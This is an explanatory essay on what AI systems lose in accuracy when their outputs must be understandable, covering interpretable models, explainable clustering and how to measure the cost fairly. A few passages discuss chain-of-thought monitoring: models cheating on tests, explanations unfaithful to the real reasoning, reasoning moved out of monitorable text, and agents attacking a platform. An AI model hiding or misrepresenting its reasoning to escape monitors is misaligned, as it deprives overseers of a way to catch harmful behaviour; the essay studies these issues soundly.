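# What AI systems lose in capability when their outputs must be understandable to people

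## What does it mean to require that an AI's output be understandable?

An AI system can reach a correct result in a way that no person can follow. Developers, users and regulators therefore sometimes require that people be able to understand some part of what the system does. The credit-scoring company FICO, for example, uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted factors such as the number of late payments. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason for this choice. Such a requirement rules out some systems that developers could otherwise build, so it may lower performance. The capability lost to the requirement is the drop in performance, or the extra resources needed to avoid that drop.

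A programmer can, for example, sort three numbers with three lines of code. The first line swaps the first and second numbers if the first is larger, the next does the same for the first and third, and the last does the same for the second and third. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023), who maintains a library of basic C functions, describes writing this code when she first tried the problem. Anybody can check it by hand on a few cases. It is not the fastest way to sort, because the compiler (the program that translates code into processor instructions) produces many branches, points where the processor has to choose what to run next.

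Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, reported that AlphaDev, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-designed routine. Call the numbers A, B and C. Both routines begin by ordering the last two so that B is no larger than C. The older routine then computes the smallest of all three. AlphaDev's routine computes only the smaller of A and B, which saves one instruction and gives the same result because C cannot be smaller than B.

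The trick is easy to understand when explained that way, but harder to understand from the raw list of instructions. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) wrote in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the shortcut looks like a mistake, and Justine took the published fragment for one until she read the C++ version that DeepMind had contributed to a standard library. DeepMind's researchers had made that version by working backwards from the instructions so that other programmers could use it. They reported that the library became up to 70% faster on short sequences and about 1.7% faster on sequences of more than 250,000 elements. In Justine's own test, her sorting program was slower with the new routines, handling 255 megabytes a second compared with 275 without them. That was one program on one computer and does not cancel DeepMind's figures, but it is a reason to measure whether readable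 code is slower before assuming that it is.

Nothing in AlphaDev's training favoured readable code. It learned to write sorting programs through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually becomes more likely to take the actions that earn high rewards. The task was set up as a single-player game. On each turn, AlphaDev received the program so far and the state of the processor's memory, then added one instruction. The reward depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs correctly and on how short or fast it was. If the reward doesn't depend on whether a programmer can read the result, training does nothing to keep it readable.

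### What people can ask to understand

A person who asks for understandable AI could be asking for any of these:

- The whole model. A doctor can work through a short scoring table by hand, adding points for age and past strokes, and see why a patient's total is high.
- An intermediate step that decides the answer. A developer might build an image classifier that first names features of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then picks the species from those names alone.
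- The justification that comes with the answer. A language model solves a school maths problem and sets out its steps, and a teacher goes through them.
- The reasoning that a system writes on the way to its answer, which a developer might search for signs that the model is about to cheat on a test.
- The behaviour itself. A robot arm can reach for one of two cups in a way that lets a bystander see early which cup it will take.

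Requiring that people understand the whole model restricts the form of its computation, but a requirement for clear justification does not. A network with billions of adjustable numbers can satisfy the second requirement.

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. The model writes one small piece of text at a time and can draw on everything already written, so its chain of thought can carry part of the computation, though it does not always do so. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model needs its chain of thought for sufficiently hard tasks, but that on easy ones the text may be a rationalisation unconnected to how the model got its answer.

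### Five properties that come apart

Interpretability is a property of the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, suited to its field of use, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Training such a model usually means minimising the average error on the data plus C times a penalty for being hard to interpret. The developer chooses C, and a larger C gives up more accuracy for simplicity. The developer can also set hard limits, such as a maximum number of factors. A black box is a formula that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. For data in tables, the constraint usually includes using few factors, but that makes no sense for photographs, because a classifier that relied on a handful of pixels would be no easier to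 understand.

Large neural networks are black boxes because of their complexity. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The lists in between, which are the network's hidden representation of the input, determine the answer, but no single number in them has to correspond to anything people have a word for.

Lipton argued that "interpretability" covers several ideas. In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. A looser sense requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning, but intuition can mislead. In a model that adds up weighted factors, for example, the weight that links vaccination to flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and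 infancy. By the strict standard, transparency depends on more than the type of model, and a very deep decision tree (a long branching series of yes-or-no questions) could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

An output's legibility is how easily a person can follow it and notice any errors in it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, compare legible outputs with the written opinions that courts produce to justify their decisions. A legible solution lets a reader judge whether the answer is right without knowing how the model reached it, so a black-box model can give legible answers.

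Checkability is stricter. Kirchner and colleagues define it by two conditions on a "prover", which writes solutions, and a weaker "verifier", which scores them. Completeness means that for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier gives it a score of 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to any wrong solution from any prover of the same family, even if that prover aims to deceive. No real verifier is perfect, so their experiments use approximate versions of both conditions.

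An output can be checkable without being legible, because a program can do the checking. Mathematicians can write proofs in a formal language in which a small program verifies each step. If a computer generated such a proof with several million steps, the program could accept all of them, and mathematicians could rely on the theorem even if no one understood why it is true.

Text can also read well and be wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied language models that look for security flaws in code. One model claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in C, would make a program reserve too little memory if they appeared inside its input. Three other language models reviewed the analysis with the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, and all three accepted it.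 Human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the text fits.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. The judge may then rely on the prediction for reasons that are not the model's. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlights look more plausible when the answer is right, even though they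 have nothing to do with how the model decided.

Reading an explanation therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Researchers have to intervene in the model and see what changes. In the security study, Li and colleagues found a pattern in one model's hidden representation that appeared when the model said it had identified a flaw, and they held that pattern constant while the model wrote its analysis. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same with each of five random patterns. This is weak evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer, since chance alone could produce such a gap about one time in twenty. Despite this evidence of faithfulness, the jury could not check the analyses. It matched the human labels exactly on 42% of that model's responses, while labelling every response "correct" would have scored 53%.

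Humanlikeness concerns behaviour. A game program plays like a human if it chooses the moves people would probably choose, and researchers measure this by how often its moves match human ones. A program that has learned from records of human games may play a natural-looking move only because people often play it in such positions, and nobody may be able to justify the move. People can also come to understand a good move that few of them would have made. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that experts took for an error. TNW (2023), a technology news site, recounts that they soon found a plan behind it and that it went on to influence how professionals play.

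### Understandable to whom, and in how much time

Any claim that an output is understandable depends on an assumption about the reader. Justine could work out AlphaDev's instructions because she writes such code herself, but most people could not, and many would struggle with the three-line version.

Emmons and colleagues grade a chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility, and reasoning in a different language from the user's question gets 0. They grade it separately for coverage, which is whether someone with the user's level of expertise could reach the same answer from it without supplying any non-trivial step. Reasoning in Chinese about an English question can therefore get 0 for legibility and full marks for coverage. They use "legibility" more narrowly than Kirchner and colleagues do, because reasoning that a person can follow scores well even when it is confused or mistaken.

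Whether a reader can understand an output depends on their time as much as their training. Kirchner and colleagues gave their human judges 45 seconds to decide whether a maths solution was correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), judges made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only for correct answers as on less optimised ones. With an hour for each solution, they might have avoided most of those errors. Lipton conceded that a "reasonable" time is subjective, though the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within bounds. Even expert readers with plenty of material differ. In the security study, two people who judged the same analyses agreed only moderately, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

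### Why the size of the cost matters

Developers often measure performance by test accuracy, the share of examples held back from training that the system gets right. They state differences in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 87% is a loss of three percentage points. The same fall raises errors from 10 to 13 per hundred answers, an increase of 30%, so the loss can look small or large depending on how it is stated. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the gap when a model trained for both correctness and easy checking scores below one trained for correctness alone.

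A developer with competitors has a reason to avoid even a modest loss of capability. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, observe that most leading developers seem to think it important that people can monitor a model's written reasoning, but that each may hesitate to accept the loss without assurance that its rivals will too. Developers also have a reason to move reasoning out of text and into the hidden representation, which could make models more efficient and more capable. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while disclosing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The disclosure drew heavy scrutiny and OpenAI released the model anyway, from which Davies and Bearman infer that reputational pressure may not be enough. The release does not show how much capability, if any, OpenAI would have lost by keeping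 the reasoning easier to monitor.

Without the requirement, people may lose a way to catch harmful behavior. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, had the system been running. But Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, or where people can verify or correct the result afterwards. They also deny that developers generally have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. If they are right, a developer who abandons interpretable models to keep up with competitors often gains nothing.

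## Why might understandability reduce performance, and why might it not?

A short argument seems to prove Rudin and colleagues wrong:

1. A developer who requires understandability can choose only from the models that people can understand.
2. Those models all belong to the larger set from which a developer without the requirement can choose.
3. The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of it.
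4. So the best understandable model cannot beat the best model overall, and it may be worse.

Limiting a developer to interpretable classifiers cannot lower the best achievable error rate. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) show this in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. Let H be all the classifiers the developer could consider, I the interpretable ones among them, and R(h) the probability that classifier h mislabels a new case. The smallest R in H is less than or equal to the smallest R in I, because every member of I is also in H. The proof doesn't depend on what "interpretable" means, so the same result holds for any restriction on which classifiers are allowed.

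The two sides of the inequality are equal if the best classifier in H is interpretable, and in that case requiring interpretability does not reduce performance. The inequality also compares the best members of the two sets, and developers can seldom identify either.

### Learning from limited data

A developer cannot measure R(h) directly, because that would take every future case. In the simplest procedure, she instead picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample of past cases. Dziugaite and colleagues split the error of the chosen classifier into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any classifier in the set she chooses from could reach. The estimation error is the additional error that arises because the classifier that does best on the sample may not be the best one in the set. Restricting the set never lowers the approximation error, but it can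 lower the estimation error, because a smaller set has fewer classifiers that fit the sample by luck.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has records of 500 patients. The best possible neural network of a certain design would misjudge 8% of new patients, but the network that best fits the records misjudges 14%. The best possible short scoring table would misjudge 10%, and the table that best fits the records misjudges 11%, so the hospital does better with the table. With 500,000 records, the network and table that best fit the records would be close to the best possible, misjudging perhaps 8.2% and 10.1% of new patients. Requiring an understandable model would then raise the hospital's error rate by about two percentage points.

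Dziugaite and colleagues use this split to explain why requiring interpretability can reduce accuracy, improve it or leave it unchanged. The upper bound on estimation error is roughly proportional to the square root of C/m, where m is the number of training examples and C is the capacity of the set of models. One measure of capacity is the largest number of examples that models in the set can label in every possible way. When m is far larger than C, the estimation error is close to zero with or without the restriction, so requiring interpretability reduces accuracy unless some interpretable model is as good as the best model. When data are scarcer, the restriction may reduce estimation error enough to maintain or improve accuracy.

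Even when data are scarce, restricting the set of models does not guarantee an improvement. If some model in the larger set makes almost no errors, the ceiling for that set can shrink as C/m, much faster than √(C/m). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, a set with a capacity of 100 and a nearly perfect member would have a ceiling of about 1%, while a restricted set with a capacity of 10 and no such member would have one of about 3%. A trained classifier may also do much better than its ceiling, so the theory does not predict how much a particular restriction will help.

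The model has other limits, most of which Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that everyone agrees on which classifiers are interpretable and decides this without consulting the training data. It also applies only to whole classifiers, not to explanations of individual predictions, so it has little bearing on a language model's written solutions.

### The cost depends on the vocabulary

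The approximation error that a restriction adds depends on which quantities the understandable model can use. Suppose points are spread evenly over a square, with features x1 and x2 each running from 0 to 1. The correct label is "yes" if x1 + x2 is greater than 1, so the boundary is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. A developer wants a decision tree in which each question compares one feature with a number, such as "Is x2 greater than 0.5?"

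She can cut the square into k vertical strips of equal width and choose one threshold for x2 in each. The diagonal falls by 1/k within a strip, so the best threshold is the diagonal's height at the middle of the strip. That leaves two small triangles of mislabelled points, each 1/(2k) wide and 1/(2k) high, with a combined area of 1/(4k²). The total error over k strips is 1/(4k), which is 25% for one strip, 12.5% for two and 6.25% for four. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 strips and 49 questions, and few people would call a tree of that size simple.

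If the developer allows the sum of the two features as a feature, a single question gives an error of zero. Whether she should allow it depends on whether the reader would understand the sum. Doctors can follow a rule that uses body mass index, which combines weight and height, as easily as one that uses weight, but a sum of forty unrelated measurements would mean nothing to them.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove a general result about how complex a decision tree must be to imitate a given rule. The tree is built from a fixed vocabulary of simple yes-or-no questions, and its complexity is measured by its depth, the longest chain of questions it can ask. For any vocabulary that is simple enough in a technical sense, exactly one of three things is true: trees cannot imitate the rule to every desired accuracy; they can, but no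 fixed limit on depth works for all data; or one constant depth is enough for any data and any accuracy.

Bressan and colleagues give the example of a rule that says whether a point lies inside a ball. A tree that asks about one coordinate at a time can never capture this rule. A tree that asks which side of a flat cut a point falls on can capture it if the cuts can be at any angle, but the tree has to grow as the data crowd closer to the ball's surface. If there is a gap around the surface that contains no data, a tree of constant depth is enough. The diagonal rule also needs a growing tree when the questions concern single features, because points packed closer to the diagonal require narrower strips. Bressan and colleagues prove only which trees exist and do not address how hard they are to find.

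### When many models are nearly as good

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often perform about equally well on the same dataset. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) use this effect to argue for simple models in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. Their Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest error. If the best model is 80% accurate and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is at least 79% accurate. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model.

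They make this precise with an example they admit is artificial, in which the simple class is a random draw from a complex class of 100,000 models. If 1% of the complex models are nearly as good as the best one, a draw of 526 has a more than 99% probability of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are that good, the same probability requires a draw of 5,156.

People don't choose simple models at random, so a further theorem replaces the random draw with three other conditions. The Rashomon set must be large, a small change to a model must change its error only slightly, and every good complex model must have a simple one close to it. The diagonal rule fails the last condition if "simple" means a tree with three or four questions about single features. Many neural networks could come close to the diagonal, so the Rashomon set might be huge, but no tree of that size is near any of them.

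Developers also cannot check the assumption that some simple model does nearly as well as the best complex one on unseen cases. Semenova and colleagues therefore suggest an indirect test. If several standard algorithms all do about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set (the models that perform nearly as well as the best one) may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is worth the effort. They also tried larger and larger classes of decision trees and polynomials on 52 datasets. In all 52, the training error of the best model fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. This suggests that extra complexity eventually stops helping within those families, but they did not compare these models with the strongest black boxes.

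Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that many models are nearly as good as the best one because the outcomes people try to predict are partly random. For example, whether a person commits a crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on whether they get a job, which is not in the data. Such noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new cases than their training results suggest. An analyst who checks on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are close to the best. The researchers showed this last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. Their argument relies on the analyst making the switch, although they also found that noise tends to make the good models more varied even without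 it.

According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity when the Rashomon effect is large, meaning that many different models predict about equally well, but the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. Identifying a bird in a clear photograph is usually such a problem, and so is solving a maths problem. The argument is therefore strongest for predictions about people's lives from tables of facts about them, and gives much less reason to expect that understandable models can be used elsewhere without losing accuracy.

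### The price of explainable clustering

Theorists have worked out how much performance can be lost by requiring understandable outputs in clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled items into groups, as a supermarket might do with its customers. The k-means method picks k centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each item to its nearest centre. The k-medians method instead minimises the sum of absolute differences across all features. In both methods, an item's group can depend on all its features at once.

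In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) studied clustering in which a decision tree must define the k groups, with one endpoint for each group and one feature in each question. Anyone can then explain a customer's group with at most k − 1 answers. The price of explainability is the cost of the best such clustering divided by the cost of the best unrestricted one, for the worst possible dataset. For two groups, they proved that the best single question at most doubles the k-medians cost and at most quadruples the k-means cost. For more groups, their upper bounds are proportional to k for medians and k² for means. They also showed that on some datasets every such tree raises the cost by a factor that grows with the logarithm of k.

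*The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) closed most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds for k-medians. Its method starts from a good unrestricted clustering and builds a tree of random cuts, each on one feature and each separating at least two centres that are still together, until every centre is alone. On average, the total distance from points to their centres is at most 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1)) times that of the starting clustering. This multiple is 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. On some datasets, no tree of this kind can achieve a multiple better than roughly ln k, so a better algorithm could not improve the guarantee by much. For k-means, which uses squared distances, the worst-case multiple is far higher, growing at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k.

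More data or computing power cannot remove this loss. It is a worst case, though, and Gupta and colleagues remark that practical datasets often have good explainable clusterings. A sum of distances 3.8 times larger also does not mean that the supermarket makes 3.8 times as many bad decisions.

How much clustering quality is lost depends on the kind of tree allowed. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) describes work by other researchers in which each question can combine several features. Such trees can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but Argov and Wagner note that the result is arguably less explainable. Allowing a tree more endpoints than there are clusters also improves the clustering, both in practice and in the worst case (*Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees*, 2024), but gives people a longer tree to read.

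### Finding the small model

Even when a good small model exists, an algorithm may fail to find it. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a dataset with 500 points clustered on the left, 500 on the right and two stray points far above, one over each cluster. The task is to form three groups. The best tree first separates the two strays from the rest and then splits left from right. ID3, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, splits left from right first because that sorts the most points. With only one split remaining, it has to group at least one stray with a distant cluster, and the clustering error grows without limit as the strays move higher. A researcher who saw only ID3's result might wrongly conclude that explainable clusterings are terrible on these data. Argov and Wagner found that CART, a similar algorithm, also did badly on real data in their larger experiments, although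 an earlier small test had suggested otherwise.

No efficient algorithm is likely to solve this problem in general. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for a vast family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. One version of decision tree learning was proved NP-hard in 1976. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) shows that finding a small tree that nearly matches a trained model is NP-hard, even if a developer can get the model's output on any input and knows that a small matching tree exists. This remains true if she will accept a tree any fixed number of times larger than necessary. Gupta and colleagues prove that, if the same belief is right, no efficient algorithm for explainable clustering can guarantee an error within about half of ln k times the best explainable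 one, where k is the number of clusters.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which requiring an understandable rule increases computing time without reducing accuracy. The example is a diagnostic rule with three short lists of yes-or-no conditions, where a patient has the disease if every condition on at least one list is true. This rule is fairly easy to read, but under a similar assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn it in that form from examples. An efficient algorithm can learn the same rule in another form by considering every possible trio of conditions and keeping those in which at least one condition holds for every sick patient in the data. With 20 features there are 40 conditions, counting negations, and 64,000 trios. Under the learned rule, a patient is sick if at least one condition in every remaining trio is true. This version can be as accurate as the readable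 one, but it may contain thousands of trios, and it needs more training examples.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and a small model for a particular hospital's data may be easy to find. They are still a reason for caution when an interpretable model does worse in a comparison, because the developer may have failed to find a better interpretable model.

### Skill that people can't put into words

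Another argument that understandability reduces performance is that some skill is tacit. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with a neural network that estimated how promising a position was. A person can follow the search, since it consists of sequences of board positions. The network learned to make its estimates from a huge number of games, and nobody can trace an estimate back to particular ones. If developers shifted computing power from the network to the search to make the moves easier to justify, the program would probably play worse. A Go master who had to justify every move and always play the one with the best justification would likewise play worse, because he would have to ignore impressions that took him years to form.

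This is the constraint argument applied to moves instead of classifiers, and it has the same gaps. It assumes that the master's unexplained judgement is good. A beginner has played few games, so his hunches are mostly noise, and he might improve by playing only moves he can justify, much as the hospital with 500 records did better with a scoring table.

This argument also assumes that the justification determines the move. A master who chooses a move freely and explains it afterwards loses only the time the explanation takes. His explanation may then be unfaithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the reasons he gives are not the ones that persuaded him. Refuting those reasons would not show that the move was bad, so if he abandons it, he may be giving up a good move because he defended it badly.

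The argument is a thought experiment, so it does not show how much weaker the master would become. The loss would be small if most strong moves also had good justifications, and large if the best moves were often the hardest for him to explain. People who want to rely on him could instead judge how far to trust him from his record, such as how often his hunches have been right. This would not change how he plays, but it would not help them spot the particular move on which he is wrong.

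## How can the cost be measured fairly?

Developers can't work out from arguments like these how much capability a particular system will lose, so researchers have to measure it. They build one system whose outputs must be understandable and a baseline without that requirement, then compare the two. Two careful teams could compare the same pair and still report very different losses.

### Three ways to state the cost

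Let P(r) be the baseline's performance with resources r, such as training data or computing time. Let Q(r, u) be the performance of a system with the same resources that must also reach understandability level u.

- The performance gap is P(r) − Q(r, u), the loss at equal resources. The legibility tax is a gap of this kind.
- The extra resources are what the understandable system needs to catch up. If it needs r′ to perform as well as the baseline does with r, the cost is r′ − r, or r′/r as a ratio.
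- The trade-off curve shows Q(r, u) at every level of u that a developer might ask for, with r fixed.

Suppose a tutoring company has a model that solves maths problems, and it wants teachers to spot the model's mistakes. It measures understandability by the share of wrong solutions that teachers catch in two minutes. It trains one version to write more clearly, then two more with weaker demands for clarity. The original model and the three new versions each get one second of computing per problem.

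| Version | Wrong solutions that teachers catch | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40% | 90% |
| Slightly clearer | 60% | 90% |
| Clearer | 75% | 89% |
| Clearest | 80% | 84% |

The six-percentage-point gap between the ordinary model and the clearest one may overstate the loss from clarity. Suppose the clearest model also solves 90% if it gets 1.2 seconds per problem, and teachers still catch 80% of its mistakes. Clarity then takes 20% more computing, which the company might hardly notice. The curve also suggests that the company asked for a slightly higher catch rate than it should have. Raising the rate from 75% to 80% accounts for five of the six lost points, so a company that settled for 75% would lose only one.

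Which figure matters depends on the developer's situation. An app that must answer within a second cannot take extra time, so its developer should look at the gap. The extra resources can also be infinite. In explainable clustering, for example, no amount of computing removes the loss on some datasets. The curve takes the most work, because researchers have to build a system at each level and need a scale for u. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, point out that the field still has no standard quantitative measure for comparing explanation methods.

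All three figures describe the model without a person checking its work. The ordinary model makes 10 mistakes per hundred problems, and a teacher who reads every solution misses 6 of them. The clearest model makes 16 mistakes, but the teacher misses only about 3. A company that cares about how many mistakes reach students might prefer the clearest model, even though it is less accurate.

### What makes a comparison fair

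Researchers usually choose a model's training settings, such as how fast it learns, by trying many. The cost of understandability looks too large if they tune the baseline more carefully than the understandable system, and too small if they neglect the baseline. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) studied prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of known examples. The original design beat later ones on a standard set of bird photographs after the researchers changed how it measures similarity and tuned its settings systematically. Some of the progress credited to new methods may therefore have come from better tuning.

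Pretraining can bias a comparison in the same way. Most image classifiers start from a network already trained on other pictures. Willard and colleagues used six such networks. Five had been trained on a general collection of photographs, and the classifiers built from them were 74% to 81% accurate. The sixth had been trained on photographs of plants and animals, and its classifier was 86% accurate. The networks also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Still, a researcher who pretrained only the interpretable model on nature photographs might conclude that interpretability does not reduce accuracy.

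Researchers should also choose the final version of each system without looking at the test data. The usual method is to hold back a validation set, pick the version that does best on it, and use the test set once. Picking a version by its test score partly rewards luck, which raised reported accuracy by 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points in Willard and colleagues' networks. If researchers pick only the understandable system this way, its loss in capability looks too small, and a bias of two points is as large as many of the losses in dispute.

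A fair comparison gives both systems the same computing power for training, tuning and answering. A language model that writes five solutions and shows the clearest one uses about five times as much computing power as a model that writes one. Ignoring this difference leads researchers to underestimate how much capability is lost by making outputs clear. Equal computing time can also be unfair when one system needs more tuning. Willard and colleagues gave each type of network 12 days of processor time for tuning, but the type with more settings took longer to reach its best accuracy, so it may not have had enough.

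The requirement must also restrict what the system does. A bird classifier that is supposed to decide from named features may pass other information along in the exact size of its scores, which researchers call leakage. It may then match the baseline because it is still partly a black box, which makes the loss in capability look too small. The same thing happens if researchers label a model interpretable because of its type when it has too many parts for anyone to follow. A requirement that is stricter than readers need makes the loss look too large, as in the last step in the tutoring company's table.

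Testing only on data from the same source as the training data can make the measured cost too high or too low. A black box might do well at one hospital by relying on a mark that the scanner there leaves on images of sicker patients. If the mark is missing at another hospital, the first test overstated what an understandable model would lose. But simple models can also fail on unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built a model of New York apartment prices that adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. A test on ordinary apartments would miss this error and could understate the cost.

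Finally, researchers can overestimate the loss in capability by forcing a trained model to use a kind of text it has never learned to work with. If they delete half of a model's working and ask it to answer from the rest, its accuracy may drop partly because the input is unfamiliar. This problem may affect a disputed study of unreadable reasoning. It would be fairer to train the model to produce understandable outputs from the start, or at least for long enough that it adapts.

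### Testing whether people understand

These conditions mostly concern P and Q, and researchers also have to measure u. Often they simply declare that a type of model, such as a decision tree, is interpretable and then try to make it more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, thought that this relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation:

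- Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help while researchers count how many of the model's errors they catch.
- Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. A volunteer might see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, or say what would have to change for the model to give another answer.
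- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers pick a measurable stand-in for understandability, such as the depth of a decision tree, and compare models on that.

Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match their claims to the level of evaluation they used. A team that has only shown that its decision trees are shorter cannot claim that doctors will make better use of them. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers rarely test language systems on real tasks because such tests are slow and have to be designed for each application.

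Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Some used a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others used a model with eight. Half of the people with each model saw its formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions agreed, apart from one unusual case. So any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

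Each person practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow the model any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Following it more closely would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model alone was more accurate than people using it. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not.

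The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates of all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth, they warned some people that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference when the warning was shown.

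A developer who had given up accuracy to get the clear model would have gained a model whose outputs people could predict better, but people's own estimates would not have improved. However, the experiments used one kind of model and one task, with members of the public recruited online. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that they could design the three-bathroom test only because they could read the formula and see what it would get wrong. An expert who inspects a model before anyone uses it may therefore benefit from transparency even if everyday users do not.

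A test of explanations can also mislead if it uses a simplified task or asks people only which explanation they prefer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether each meal had more than a certain share of fat. The AI explained itself either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. People who had to predict the AI's answer trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. People who had to judge the fat themselves with the AI's help trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at noticing the AI's errors when it showed similar meals.

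### Measuring accuracy and understanding together

Few studies measure both what a model loses and what people gain. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both on two public-policy tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of students. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of houses.

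They trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model on each task. They measured overall accuracy and precision among the top quarter, which is the share of "yes" predictions that are right among the 25% of cases the model ranks highest. The table gives the results for five of the seven models.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
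|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (black box) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Linear regression (interpretable) | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Decision tree (interpretable) | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box beat the best interpretable model by about one percentage point in overall accuracy on both tasks. In precision among the top quarter, the best models of each kind were equal for students, but the black box was seven points ahead for houses. An assessor's office that can visit only a quarter of the houses should care about that precision. A researcher who reported only overall accuracy would have led the office to believe that interpretability barely reduced performance.

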